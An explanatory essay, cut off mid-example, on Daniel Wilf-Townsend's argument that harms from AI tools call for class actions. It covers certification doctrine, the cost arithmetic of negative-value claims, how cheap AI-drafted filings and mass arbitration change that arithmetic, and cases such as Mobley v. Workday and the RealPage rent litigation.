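# Daniel Wilf-Townsend on AI, class actions and mass claims

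## Why Wilf-Townsend thinks AI harms call for class actions

Daniel Wilf-Townsend is an associate professor at Georgetown University Law Center who studies consumer protection and civil procedure, the rules courts follow in non-criminal disputes. Before entering academia, he represented consumers, workers and government bodies in class actions and constitutional cases at the firm Gupta Wessler, according to Georgetown Law. In *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) asks when people harmed by AI tools can sue as a group. The draft dates from March 2025, and the *Washington University Law Review* published the final article in 2026.

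Wilf-Townsend's article is about lawsuits over AI, such as a challenge to a biased hiring screen or to a pricing program that raises rents. He mostly leaves aside lawsuits that AI helps to write. He criticizes writers on AI regulation for concentrating on what the law should forbid and giving much less attention to the procedure for enforcing it. He argues that wherever a law lets private people sue, much will depend on whether they can sue together.

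### How a class action works

An American lawsuit usually settles the rights only of the people named in it. In a class action, however, one or more named plaintiffs sue for themselves and for a larger group of absent members, some of whom may not know they have a claim. For example, if an investment firm's automated adviser steers thousands of customers into products in breach of the firm's legal duties, one customer can sue for all of them, and the result will generally bind them all.

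Since the absent members take no part, a judge must first decide that the case may proceed in this form. Lawyers call that decision certification. In federal courts the conditions come from Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which dates from 1937 and took its modern shape in 1966. The Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits* (2024) lists four that every class must meet, with the burden of proof on the side that wants the class:

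- Numerosity: the group is too large for everyone to join by name. More than 40 members will generally do.
- Commonality: the members share a legal or factual question whose answer matters to all their claims. The Supreme Court made this harder to show in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011).
- Typicality: the named plaintiffs' claims resemble everyone else's.
- Adequacy: the named plaintiffs and their lawyers are competent to protect the absent members and have no conflict of interest with them.

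The case must also fit a category in Rule 23(b). Civil rights plaintiffs who want a court order against a discriminatory practice use Rule 23(b)(2), which covers defendants who have treated the whole group alike. Rule 23(b)(1) applies when separate suits would subject the defendant to incompatible demands, or when early claimants would empty a limited fund. Most suits for money go under Rule 23(b)(3), which also requires plaintiffs to show that common questions outweigh individual ones (the predominance requirement) and that a class action is superior to the other available ways of deciding the dispute.

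Absent members of a Rule 23(b)(3) class receive notice and may opt out, which preserves their right to sue alone. Those who do nothing are bound by the judgment, whether the class wins or loses, under the rules of preclusion, which determine when a judgment stops people from litigating the same claim or issue again. Most class actions settle, and a settlement can bind absent members too, so a judge must hold a hearing and find the terms fair before they take effect. Preclusion is what makes class actions attractive to defendants, because one case ends the matter with everyone who stayed in.

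Two other procedures also handle claims in bulk. One is multidistrict litigation (MDL), in which a panel of seven federal judges transfers similar cases from around the country to one judge for pretrial work, while each remains a separate case. Writing as the panel's chair, Caldwell (2024) explains in *Inside the JPML* that the cases must share factual questions but that, unlike in most damages class actions, those questions need not predominate. Cases that survive the pretrial stage are supposed to return to their home courts for trial, but few do. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Statistical Analysis of Multidistrict Litigation Under 28 U.S.C. § 1407* (2025) counts 1,309,868 cases centralized since 1968, of which the panel had sent back 17,678, a little over 1 percent. An MDL can contain class actions, and 107 of the 158 MDLs pending in September 2025 included class allegations.

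Mass arbitration arises from contracts that send disputes to a private arbitrator and forbid class actions. Courts now enforce these clauses. Lawyers can respond by filing hundreds or thousands of separate but similar arbitration demands against one company. Each claimant has to sign up, and the results don't bind anyone who doesn't.

### Three reasons for suing together

Wilf-Townsend treats machine learning as a general-purpose technology that banks, hospitals, retailers and law firms all adapt to their own uses. In surveys he cites, 20 percent of businesses had adopted AI in at least one unit or function in 2017, and 72 percent had by 2024. Misconduct spread across so many businesses is hard for an agency to police. A state attorney general has a limited staff and tends to pursue a few obvious or egregious violations, whereas the affected customers and employees are close to the wrongdoing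 and often learn of it first. He reasons that the more scattered the misconduct is, the more useful it is to let those people sue.

Wilf-Townsend is less certain how widely liability will be spread. If Meta trains a model and releases it openly, a health-care company adapts it, a hospital licenses the resulting product, and a clinician uses it on a patient with bad results, the law could hold any of the four responsible. He compares two extremes, a steel beam and a word processor. If a beam causes harm, the likely defendants are its manufacturer and the construction company, and hardly ever the building's tenants. If someone writes a deceptive advertisement on a word processor, the writer is liable and the software company is not. If AI tools turn out to be like beams, a few developers would face most of the claims and an agency might be able to monitor them, but if they are more like word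 processors, there would be many more potential defendants. He expects that in several important fields the law will have to reach many users, because so many companies now build products on models that others trained. Legislators can shift the balance by choosing where liability falls.

All of this supports private lawsuits of any kind. The case for class actions depends on the other two premises. The next one would hold even in the steel-beam world.

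That premise is that AI tools cause harm at scale. Companies buy them because one system can do work that used to need many people, so a defect in the system reaches everyone it serves. A human adviser who misunderstands the firm's legal duties gives bad advice to their own clients, while a recommendation tool with the same error gives it to the whole customer base. Similarly, a badly designed diagnostic program can affect patients across several hospital systems, far more than one physician who keeps making the same mistake. Many people end up with very similar claims against the same defendant, and deciding those claims one at a time would waste effort and risk inconsistent results. The premise is plausible for tools that treat everyone alike, but weaker for a chatbot that has a different conversation with every customer. Much of the rest of his article deals with this difficulty.

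Wilf-Townsend's last premise is that AI can turn a valid claim into a negative-value claim, one that costs more to pursue than it would recover. Consumer claims often have negative value because the loss is small, perhaps a few hundred dollars. AI can have the same effect by raising the cost of litigation. To prove that an algorithm caused a wrong, a plaintiff may need its design records, which may belong to an outside vendor. Experts may have to test the system and explain its behavior in terms a court can follow, and the defendant will hire experts to dispute their methods. A company that regards its algorithm as a trade secret has reason to resist disclosure at every step.

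In his example, a provable claim for $100,000 is worth bringing if the litigation costs $30,000 but not if it costs $200,000, even though the wrong and the loss are the same. Aggregating claims helps because much of the extra cost comes from answering questions about the algorithm, and every claimant can use the answers.

The arithmetic is worth carrying a little further than he does. Suppose that $170,000 of the $200,000 pays for expert work on the algorithm and $30,000 for matters particular to one claimant. If *n* claimants split the expert bill, each claim costs

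$30,000 + $170,000 / *n*.

Two claimants would spend $115,000 each, which is still too much. Three would spend about $86,700 each and recover more than they spent. With a hundred claimants, each would spend $31,700, close to the cost of a case that doesn't involve an algorithm.

Three people, though, can share costs without a class action, by hiring one lawyer and suing jointly or by sharing experts through an MDL. So the $100,000 example shows why claimants should pool their costs more than why they need a procedure that binds strangers. Small claims are a much better argument for class actions. In *Baker v. CVS*, a proposed class action in Massachusetts, a job applicant alleges that an AI-scored video interview amounted to an illegal lie detector test, with potential statutory damages of $500 a person. If claims of that size needed the same $170,000 of expert work, 340 claimants would only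 break even, and only if no claim required individual attention. If the lawyers also had to spend $500 on each person's circumstances, the suit would lose money however many claimants there were. Predominance therefore matters economically too, because sharing the common costs does not make small claims worth bringing when they raise many individual questions.

These calculations assume the plaintiff will win and ignore statutes that make a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's legal fees. They would also change if litigation became cheaper.

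### What he concedes

Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that class actions have limits and can create bad incentives. They also work only after the harm, so they are a poor fit for injuries that money cannot repair. Some mass disputes might go better before an administrative agency that resolves claims in bulk, or in a negotiation designed for the particular problem. Plaintiffs may also be unable to get a class certified, since courts have spent two decades tightening the requirements and enforcing contracts that waive class actions. In *The transaction explosion and the cost of judgment*, an article on rising caseloads written for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Wilf-Townsend (2026) describes class actions as "powerful in only limited domains".

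Wilf-Townsend (2026) made his most serious qualification that May in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, where he argues that courts move too slowly to set the basic rules for AI. His main example is the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which began in 2023 and had passed 1,300 docket entries without coming near a resolution in the trial court. Meanwhile, the industry had grown so large that a judge would hesitate to rule against its central practice, whatever the merits. He recommends that lawmakers consider agency rules, bright-line liability rules, safe harbors for companies that meet set standards, and independent auditors.

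This is in tension with the law review article, which counts the development of law for new technologies among the benefits of private suits. The two positions are compatible if agencies write the rules and class actions mainly collect compensation under them. One of his examples, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, shows a class action collecting compensation. It is the one copyright ruling that he credits with producing major liability for an AI company, and it led to a $1.5 billion class settlement. The liability rested on a narrow theory of piracy, since the judge held that training the models on the books was itself fair use.

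### The case against private enforcement

Other lawyers doubt that private plaintiffs should enforce AI statutes at all. In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a 2025 paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, Goldberg and Hansen urge states to leave enforcement of any new AI law to their attorneys general. They oppose the private right of action, a provision that lets individuals sue over violations of a statute. Both practice at Shook Hardy & Bacon, a firm that defends companies, while Wilf-Townsend used to represent plaintiffs.

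They object that when a statute sets a penalty for each violation and requires no injury, a lawyer can profit by finding a technical breach that a company repeats thousands of times, multiplying the penalty by the number of violations, and demanding a settlement. They point to the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which regulates the collection of fingerprints and similar data. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that people could sue under the act without showing harm beyond the violation itself. Filings rose from 9 in the year before the ruling to 134 in the year after. White Castle, a restaurant chain that scanned the fingerprints of about 9,500 employees, faced potential liability of $17 billion.

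Goldberg and Hansen also cite a study that found average payouts of $506 to plaintiffs and $11.5 million to lawyers. Those figures compare one person's payment with the fee for representing an entire class, so they do not show what share of the money the lawyers took.

They say an attorney general investigates before suing, can work out whether the developer or the user was at fault, and can let a company fix an honest mistake. They report that California's attorney general brought companies into compliance in 75 percent of the privacy cases where the office sent a notice to cure.

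Wilf-Townsend has a good answer to part of this, because the California figure covers only violations the office had already found, and he argues that agencies will miss most scattered misconduct. Goldberg and Hansen accept that people with real injuries should be able to sue, and maintain that existing law already lets them. But a right to sue is of little use when the case costs $200,000 and pays $100,000, and they do not explain how an injured person would pay for the experts. A class action for people with small but real losses is compatible with their own principle that private litigation exists to compensate the injured.

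Federal courts already screen out some class actions because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) lets them award damages only to class members who each suffered a concrete injury. State courts are not bound by that limit, which is why the Illinois litigation could grow as it did. One option Wilf-Townsend offers legislators is to impose liability without proof of a changed outcome, but such statutes would face the objection that some class members suffered no concrete injury.

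He says much less about settlement pressure and mentions bad incentives in only one sentence. The Congressional Research Service, by contrast, treats it as a recognized risk that defendants will settle weak claims to avoid ruin and that class lawyers will put fees ahead of relief when they bargain. Goldberg and Hansen add that, because of preclusion, a modest settlement for a mostly uninjured class could extinguish the claim of a member who was badly hurt. The right to opt out protects that member only if they receive the notice and understand it.

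If algorithms are expensive to litigate, as Wilf-Townsend assumes, they are expensive for defendants too, which adds to the pressure to settle. A company that fears disclosing its system may pay to avoid discovery even when it did nothing wrong. Certification does little to screen out bad claims, because it mainly tests whether claims are alike, and bad claims can be alike too.

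## Whether cheap AI-written claims would weaken the case for class actions

If legal work became almost free, AI misconduct would still be scattered across many businesses, and one faulty system would still harm many people in the same way. Wilf-Townsend's third premise, that many claims cost more to bring than they would recover, seems less secure. A tool that drafts complaints for almost nothing should make many of these negative-value claims worth bringing, and people could then sue alone. The main text of his law review article does not address this possibility, and a footnote distinguishes his subject from the literature on how lawyers and courts use AI. The answer has to come from existing doctrine, other writers, and his own example with different numbers.

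In his Niskanen Center piece, Wilf-Townsend writes that transactions, and therefore disputes, have multiplied, while the cost of legally trained experts' time has outpaced inflation for generations. American courts treat due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, as a balance between the benefits of more procedure and its costs. Wilf-Townsend concludes that the balance shifts as expert attention becomes more expensive, and he wants reformers to use that flexibility to experiment with new ways of handling large volumes of disputes.

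Cheap AI-written claims add to the volume. They do nothing about the price of judgment unless someone can also decide them more cheaply.

### Which claims become worth bringing alone

Suppose again that litigating a $100,000 claim costs $200,000, with $170,000 going to experts and $30,000 to legal work particular to the claimant. The table compares that claim with two others, using assumed costs. It shows what happens if AI makes the legal work 90 percent cheaper, and then if it also halves the cost of proof.

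| Claim | Recovery | Cost before AI | Legal work 90% cheaper | Proof also 50% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcharge shown by receipts | $3,000 | $5,000 | $500 | $500 |
| Large claim about an algorithm | $100,000 | $200,000 | $173,000 | $88,000 |
| Small claim about an algorithm | $500 | $170,500 | $170,050 | $85,050 |

Cheap drafting is enough to make the overcharge claim worth bringing alone, because writing was its only expense. The $100,000 claim becomes worth bringing alone only if the expert bill falls below $97,000. That may well happen, since AI can test software. But part of the bill pays for a fight over access to the defendant's records, and a company that guards its algorithm will resist a request just as hard however little it cost to write.

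The $500 claim is far from viable, and court fees alone would take much of it. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, put the federal filing fee at $405, about double the median fee in state courts. A state-law claim like the one in *Baker v. CVS* usually couldn't be brought in federal court on its own anyway, because suits between citizens of different states need more than $75,000 in dispute. Courts can waive the fee for poor litigants, and winners can usually recover it, but someone must still pay the expert.

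Cheaper legal work also helps class actions. If lawyers spend $500 on each member's circumstances to recover $500, the class action loses money however many members it has. If AI cut that work to $50 a member, and the court accepted the result, each claim would leave $450 toward the $170,000 of shared expert costs. A class of 378 members would then be enough to cover those costs.

Some people will not sue, however cheap it becomes, because they don't know that anything happened to them. Shah and Levy point out that a chatbot can tell someone with a grievance that the law offers a remedy. But an applicant rejected by a biased hiring screen may not know they have a grievance. A class action can include that applicant even if they never ask about their rights.

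### More people are suing alone

Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million non-prisoner federal civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026 and matched 46 million docket entries to them. For most of that time, about 11 percent of cases had a self-represented party. The share was 11.4 percent in 2023, then rose to 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. Almost all the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, who filed an average of 19,705 cases a year in 2015–2022 and 39,167 in 2025. Lawyers kept filing about as many cases as before.

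The increase is concentrated in case types where people often represented themselves before AI, such as civil rights and foreclosure. The share barely changed in patent, product liability and other types where they rarely did. A claim that needs experts to analyze an algorithm looks much more like the second group, so there is little sign yet that people are bringing Wilf-Townsend's kind of claim on their own. The study leaves out MDLs and organized mass filings, so it can't show whether AI is increasing those.

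Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. The sample included complaints filed by lawyers and by people without lawyers. The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share it flagged rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 18 percent in early 2026.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that none of this proves AI caused the increase. Household debt had reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and federal agencies were retreating from enforcement, which leaves people to fend for themselves. The writer also distrusts AI detectors, which can mistake non-native English speakers' prose for machine text and are less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of writing.

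The causal objection is correct, as Shah and Levy concede, because everyone got access to the tools at once, which leaves no comparison group. But the rival explanations also have problems. People who fall behind on debts mostly come to court as defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly, though hardship could still stop plaintiffs from hiring lawyers. The enforcement cuts that the writer describes came in 2025, after the share had jumped in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024. One false alarm in 800 older complaints is a decent record for the detector, although it doesn't show how much AI text the detector misses. The reply wrongly treats all 1,600 complaints as the work of people without lawyers, so the 18 percent is not the rate of AI use among people without lawyers.

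### Who checks the claim

A lawyer paid only out of the recovery has a reason to examine a claim before taking it, and turns away weak claims as well as small ones. Cheap drafting lets people file either kind without a lawyer. Kim (2026) reports in *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* that Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, spends most days going through documents from people without lawyers. Some of these people have cases too weak or too small to interest a lawyer, and Braswell reads each document carefully.

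The federal rules require self-represented people to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a complaint, but someone who relies on a chatbot for the law may have no good way to check what it says. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) scored 12,842 self-represented complaints for signs of AI drafting. Among free-form complaints written after ChatGPT's release, the flagged ones cited many more authorities than the rest but won no more often. Courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged complaints and 53.6 percent of the others. This doesn't show that AI hurt these cases, since people with weaker claims may be more likely to use it.

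Shah and Levy, by contrast, found little change in how self-represented cases end. Judges dismissed about 60 percent of quickly resolved cases before AI and 63 percent after. The two results are compatible because Cohen-Sasson estimates that AI accounts for about 14 percent of the freely written complaints, and a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher in that share of cases would raise the overall rate by about one point.

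*AI-Generated Claims Become Litigation Pressure* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, advises businesses to ask courts for legal fees when a claim is frivolous or in bad faith, and for orders that make repeat offenders get a judge's permission before they sue again. Such orders would miss many of the new filers, because Cohen-Sasson finds AI-flagged complaints disproportionately among people who appear in the data for the first time. Both remedies also work only after a judge has read the papers. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare for US federal courts* describes a plaintiff named Sauve who used ChatGPT and Claude to write a new complaint, with 50 additional filings. Court staff had to process every one before Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case in a 14-page ruling.

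The claimant doesn't pay for the court's time. Shah and Levy found that by the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158 percent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. If 10,000 people bring near-identical claims and each claim takes a judge three hours, the total is 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of one judge's work. A class action would let the court examine the common question once and vet one team of lawyers for everybody. Cheap claims strengthen Wilf-Townsend's argument on this point, because he lists conserving judicial resources among the purposes of aggregation.

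AI can also help lawyers check claims. Bloomberg Government's *AI Is Disrupting Mass Torts With the Promise of Lower Costs* (2026) reports that it can screen out meritless claims in mass injury cases. A firm has good reason to use it this way if it expects to pay for losing claims, but less reason if it expects a quick settlement.

### What an arbitration demand costs the company

In arbitration, the company's costs can matter more than the claimant's. Lawyers turned to mass arbitration after the Supreme Court upheld class-action waivers in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). They expect companies to settle early rather than pay to arbitrate each demand, according to Weil's *Litigation Trends 2025*, which is written from the defense side. Defense lawyers complain in the National Law Review that businesses have to pay arbitration fees regardless of the merits.

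A company that receives 5,000 demands for $500 each, and would owe $2,000 in fees for every case that goes forward, faces $10 million in fees over claims worth at most $2.5 million. The $2,000 is an assumption, since fee schedules differ and change. If only one claim in ten is valid, the company owes $250,000 on the merits, but it would still save $7.75 million by paying all 5,000 claimants in full instead of letting every case go forward.

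The same arithmetic applies to a single claimant. A company that must spend $2,000 to contest a $500 demand has reason to pay the $500. So a claim that isn't worth litigating in court can be worth bringing in arbitration, and AI makes the demand easier to write. This is the most direct threat to the negative-value argument for class actions, at least for customers who know they have a claim and are willing to file it.

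Arbitration providers can reduce the pressure by changing their fees. Schmitz (2026), in *Promise and Pitfalls of AI In Mass Arbitration*, describes how the American Arbitration Association, a large provider, updated its rules to include a one-time initiation fee. In the example, a flat fee to open all 5,000 cases would postpone the large bill until individual cases went forward. That gives the company time to contest weak demands, but it also makes a valid $500 claim less worth filing.

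Contracts can have a similar effect. Batching clauses make similar demands proceed in groups while the rest wait, and staging clauses require a few test cases to go first. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Private Power, Public Harm* (2025), a report from the business side, collects decisions upholding both. But in *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states refused to enforce an arbitration agreement because it found the rules for mass claims unfair to consumers.

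### Why a company might come to prefer a class settlement

A company that defeats 999 customers in separate cases can still face the same issue from the thousandth, because each judgment generally binds only the people who took part. But since *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), a federal court may stop a defendant who has lost on an issue from contesting it against a new plaintiff.

Judges can refuse to do this when it would be unfair, for instance when earlier cases came out both ways. Even so, if the plaintiff has a 5 percent chance of winning each of 100 independent cases, the company has only about a 0.6 percent chance of winning all of them. Arbitration offers the company some protection because one award usually has little effect on other people's cases, but for the same reason the company's victories don't end the dispute.

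Until now, few people with small claims have filed them. A class waiver was valuable to a company mainly because it made most claims disappear, and the time limit for suing eventually extinguished the rest. AI could change this by making claims easier to file. Suppose a million customers each have a possible $500 claim and the company could settle with all of them as a class for $20 million. If each arbitration costs the company $2,000 in fees, $1,000 in defense costs and $500 in compensation, the class settlement becomes cheaper once about 5,700 customers file, which is less than 0.6 percent of them.

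Batching raises that threshold. If it cut fees and defense costs from $3,000 to $300 a claim, the class settlement would become cheaper only after 25,000 customers filed. Companies therefore have good reason to keep their class waivers if courts accept batching. If courts reject it, companies can still choose not to enforce the waiver and negotiate with a class.

But a class settlement binds only the members who stay in the class. In the example, the settlement is worth $20 a person before lawyers' fees, while an arbitration demand might bring $500. Customers who can have AI write the demand have good reason to opt out, and if several thousand do, the company pays for a settlement that leaves their claims unresolved. It would have to offer members more to keep them. So cheap individual claims could make class settlements more expensive for defendants while reducing the finality that makes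 them attractive.

### When both sides have AI

All of these figures depend on cheaper legal work making lawsuits cheaper. A post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology disputes this for adversarial work. Each side has reason to drive up the other's costs, so the total cost can stay high even when every task becomes cheaper.

A textbook model of contests, associated with the economist Gordon Tullock, shows how this can happen. A claimant with *V* dollars at stake and a company with *W* dollars at stake both buy legal work at the same price, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the work done. Each keeps buying until one more hour adds as much to its expected result as it costs. The claimant then wins with probability

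*V* / (*V* + *W*)

and spends

*V*²*W* / (*V* + *W*)².

The price of legal work appears in neither formula. If AI halves the price, both sides buy twice as much work, and the odds and the bills stay the same.

In this model, suing together remains an advantage however cheap legal work becomes, because it equalizes the stakes. Suppose ten people each have a $100,000 claim, and the company expects that losing to one of them will mean paying all ten. It therefore defends the first case as if $1 million were at stake. The first claimant has a one in eleven chance of winning and spends about $8,300 for an expected recovery of about $9,100. If the ten sue together, both sides have $1 million at stake and the odds are even. The group spends $250,000 and expects to recover $500,000, which leaves each member $25,000 instead of about $800.

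The model leaves out the merits, which is a large omission. More argument won't help much against a clear receipt, and judges limit discovery and the length of briefs. The model fits best where the facts are technical and experts can disagree for a long time, as they can about algorithms.

Early evidence suggests more work per case. Shah and Levy found that by mid-2025, docket entries per case in the first 180 days had risen 38 percent for self-represented cases and 23 percent for represented ones, while cases ended no faster. They warn of an arms race. Law360's *AI Speeds Up Litigation Tasks But Not Overall Pace Of Cases* (2026) similarly reports that lawyers are finishing tasks faster without speeding up their cases.

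Engstrom (2023) predicted that legal technology would favor corporations and large law firms because they have privileged access to data and technical skill. Drafting tools have since spread far more widely than that prediction suggests, but the point about data still holds in disputes over algorithms, where the defendant often has most of the evidence.

### Making judgment cheaper

In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, Arbel (2025) expects lower legal costs to produce a litigation boom. He argues that courts have historically coped with heavy caseloads by shrinking people's rights, and he would rather they brought AI into their own work before the pressure builds. Along these lines, Shah and Levy suggest that judges could use AI more freely than current guidance allows (the guidance bars federal judges from using it to draft opinions), or that Congress could create a new lower court that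 sorts the simplest cases mostly with AI.

At summary judgment, a judge can end a case without a trial if the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. Abramowicz (2026) thinks judges already weigh the cost of a trial when they make that decision, and should do so openly. If AI then made trials cheaper, more cases could go to trial.

Wilf-Townsend's due process argument depends on the rising cost of expert judgment, so it would be somewhat weaker if Arbel's program worked. A court that could decide a $500 claim accurately for a few dollars would have much less need to group claims to save time. But it would still need the evidence about the algorithm, and a claimant suing alone would still face a company that is also defending against everyone who might sue next.

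## When AI makes claims alike and when it makes them different

People can sue as a class only if their claims are alike enough, even if a class action would save a lot of money. Wilf-Townsend thinks AI can make claims more or less alike. When one system takes over decisions that many people used to make separately, claims become more alike, which he calls the homogenizing effect. Claims become less alike when a company uses AI to replace uniform treatment with personalized treatment (the differentiating effect). AI may also change how much it costs a court to examine each class member's circumstances, which he calls the proof effect.

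### One algorithm in place of many managers

In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), women who worked for Wal-Mart sued over discrimination in pay and promotion decisions, which the company left largely to local managers. The law professor Peter Salib recounts in *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions* (2022) that their expert compared men and women region by region and concluded that only discrimination could explain the gaps. The Supreme Court refused to let the class proceed. The majority reasoned that proving one manager had abused their discretion would show nothing about another, and it found no "glue" holding together the reasons for so many separate decisions.

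Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that the women did share a question: whether Wal-Mart had a company-wide policy that could support a discrimination claim. Salib agrees and thinks the majority confused having a common question with being able to win on it.

Wilf-Townsend asks what would have happened if Wal-Mart had run these decisions through a single algorithm. Experts could test it for bias and examine its design, and lawyers could ask what the company knew when it adopted it. The answers would bear on every woman's claim, so commonality would be much easier to show. Predominance could still be a problem, because even a biased algorithm turns some people down for good reasons and the amount of lost pay differs for each woman.

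### Software that recommends a price

RealPage sells software that suggests rents to landlords, who used to keep records by hand and telephone competitors to check their prices. By 2020, landlords were managing 19.7 million homes with its products. Renters allege that landlords colluded by letting the software set their rents. The defendants reply that it only recommended rents, which each landlord was free to reject. If that is right, the case starts to look like *Dukes*, with landlords in place of managers. The renters say the recommendations were orders, which RealPage enforced as a cartel would.

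How much the dispute matters depends on what the renters have to prove. If the wrong is pooling confidential data, a landlord commits it by joining, even if it rejects a third of the recommendations. The rejections would then mainly affect how much each tenant overpaid. If the renters must prove an agreement to follow the recommended prices, each landlord's record of accepting and rejecting them becomes evidence about liability. The government's settlement addresses the data, with RealPage agreeing to stop using competitors' nonpublic information to determine rents, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

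Many of the defendants in the renters' suit have settled. The nation's largest landlord agreed to pay $50 million, Fortune (2025) reported. In May 2026, eleven landlords agreed to pay $218 million without admitting fault, according to Multifamily Dive. On October 15, 2026, the court gave final approval to 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth $359.9 million. The suit continues against others, according to the law firm Robins Kaplan's page *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*.

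That large sum is weak evidence that a court would let renters try their claims together. The judge approved the class for settlement purposes, as Hausfeld's *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action* notes, and defendants who want to settle have no reason to dispute that the claims are alike. Under *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), a judge approving such a class must still find that common questions predominate but need not ask whether a trial would be manageable.

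The deals have also limited what public enforcers can do. Law360 reports that in July 2026 the judge ruled that the deals barred five attorneys general from seeking damages for their residents, leaving compensation to the class action, but still allowed them to seek fines.

MultiPlan helps health insurers set what they pay doctors and hospitals. It used to negotiate with these providers, but now has an automated tool. An estimated 100,000 health plans, covering more than 60 million people, use it. Providers have brought proposed class actions alleging that this amounts to price fixing. MultiPlan has answered that its figures are an opening offer and that insurers decide how to use them. In June 2025 a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss the main antitrust claims, but did not decide whether the providers can sue as a class.

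Bargaining makes the providers' losses vary more than the renters'. A large hospital may negotiate a higher offer, while a small practice accepts the first one. MultiPlan treats the tool's details as proprietary, so it is unclear whether the tool uses machine learning. That hardly matters here, because even a simple formula would make claims more alike if hundreds of insurers relied on it.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

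Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software and got none of them. Some rejections came within hours, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340. Mobley sued Workday. The judge rejected his claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let him argue disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group more than others.

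In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claims against Workday to go forward as a collective action, which resembles a class action except that people must opt in. She reasoned that using AI to score and screen applicants was a unified policy, and that applicants could prove its effect on people over 40 with common evidence, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explained that at that early stage it didn't matter that the applicants had applied for different jobs or that employers might have used the software differently. Workday would get another chance to object after the two sides exchanged evidence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

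Workday is now using that chance. In July 2026 it failed to get an immediate appeal on whether applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's case page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* In September the plaintiffs also asked Judge Lin to certify nationwide classes. On November 10 Workday opposed them and asked her to break up the collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both filings.

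Workday argues that employers' own recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says the case involves three separate features, built by two companies and trained on different data, that each customer switches on and configures. For most people in the collective, it says, there is no evidence that any of the features scored them.

Some of this looks fixable. The court could put each feature in a separate class with its own common question. Workday counted 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not, so usage records seem to exist, at least for employers. The plaintiffs could use those records to limit their classes. Configuration is a harder problem. If employers chose different settings and their recruiters could ignore the results, the software fed into hundreds of different decision processes, and the case becomes more like *Dukes* again.

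Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, whether or not an employer had enabled the features. This argument is weaker than it sounds because most applications fail anyway. By the plaintiffs' figures, employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million offers, or about 8 for every 100 applications. If a biased tool cut an older applicant's chance of an offer from 8 percent to 4 percent, failures would rise from 92 in 100 to 96 in 100, and no one could detect the difference from the accounts of people who were turned down.

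Comparing success rates by age could reveal it. But Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages and that their expert declined to give an opinion on causation. If so, that is a much more serious gap in the age claim. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

### A different conversation for every customer

Wilf-Townsend uses an investment brokerage to illustrate how AI can make claims different. Customers used to pick from a small range of products, with help from staff or after reading summaries. The firm now offers many more products through a chatbot. Fewer customers buy any one product, and some may get a product designed only for them, so a class action over a particular product becomes less practical. Customers also have different conversations with the chatbot. Consumer protection claims often depend on what a company told its customers, so a court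 might have to read every exchange.

Even customers who ask the same question may get different answers, because developers add some randomness to language models to improve the results. Wilf-Townsend cites a reporter who asked a New York City chatbot whether landlords had to accept housing vouchers. The reporter got a yes, but ten colleagues who asked the same question all got a no.

He cautions against making too much of this, because human advisers don't give everyone the same advice either, and a chatbot that replaces them may leave claims no more varied than before. AI creates a new obstacle only when it adds variation that matters to the legal claim. If the brokerage had to tell every customer about its commission and the chatbot never did, the omission would be the same in 50,000 otherwise different conversations. If the customers claimed instead that the chatbot had misdescribed the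 risks, its exact words to each of them would matter.

Conversations with a chatbot can leave a transcript, unlike most conversations with human advisers. Reading 50,000 transcripts at 20 minutes each would take lawyers about 16,700 hours. A language model could sort them, and lawyers could check 1,000 of its decisions in about 330 hours. So AI may help courts deal with some of the variation it creates, if they accept its results as evidence.

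### Rerunning the class's data

In the example he calls Algorithmic Diagnosis, a medical company sells a screening tool for early-stage cancers. The tool runs on Algorithm A, which turns out to have a negligent design. Another program, Algorithm Z, meets the standard of care, and it can analyze the same patient data. Under the law in his example, a patient has a valid claim if three things are true:

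1. Algorithm A misdiagnosed the patient.
2. Algorithm Z would have diagnosed the patient correctly.
3. The patient suffered an injury from not getting the correct diagnosis.

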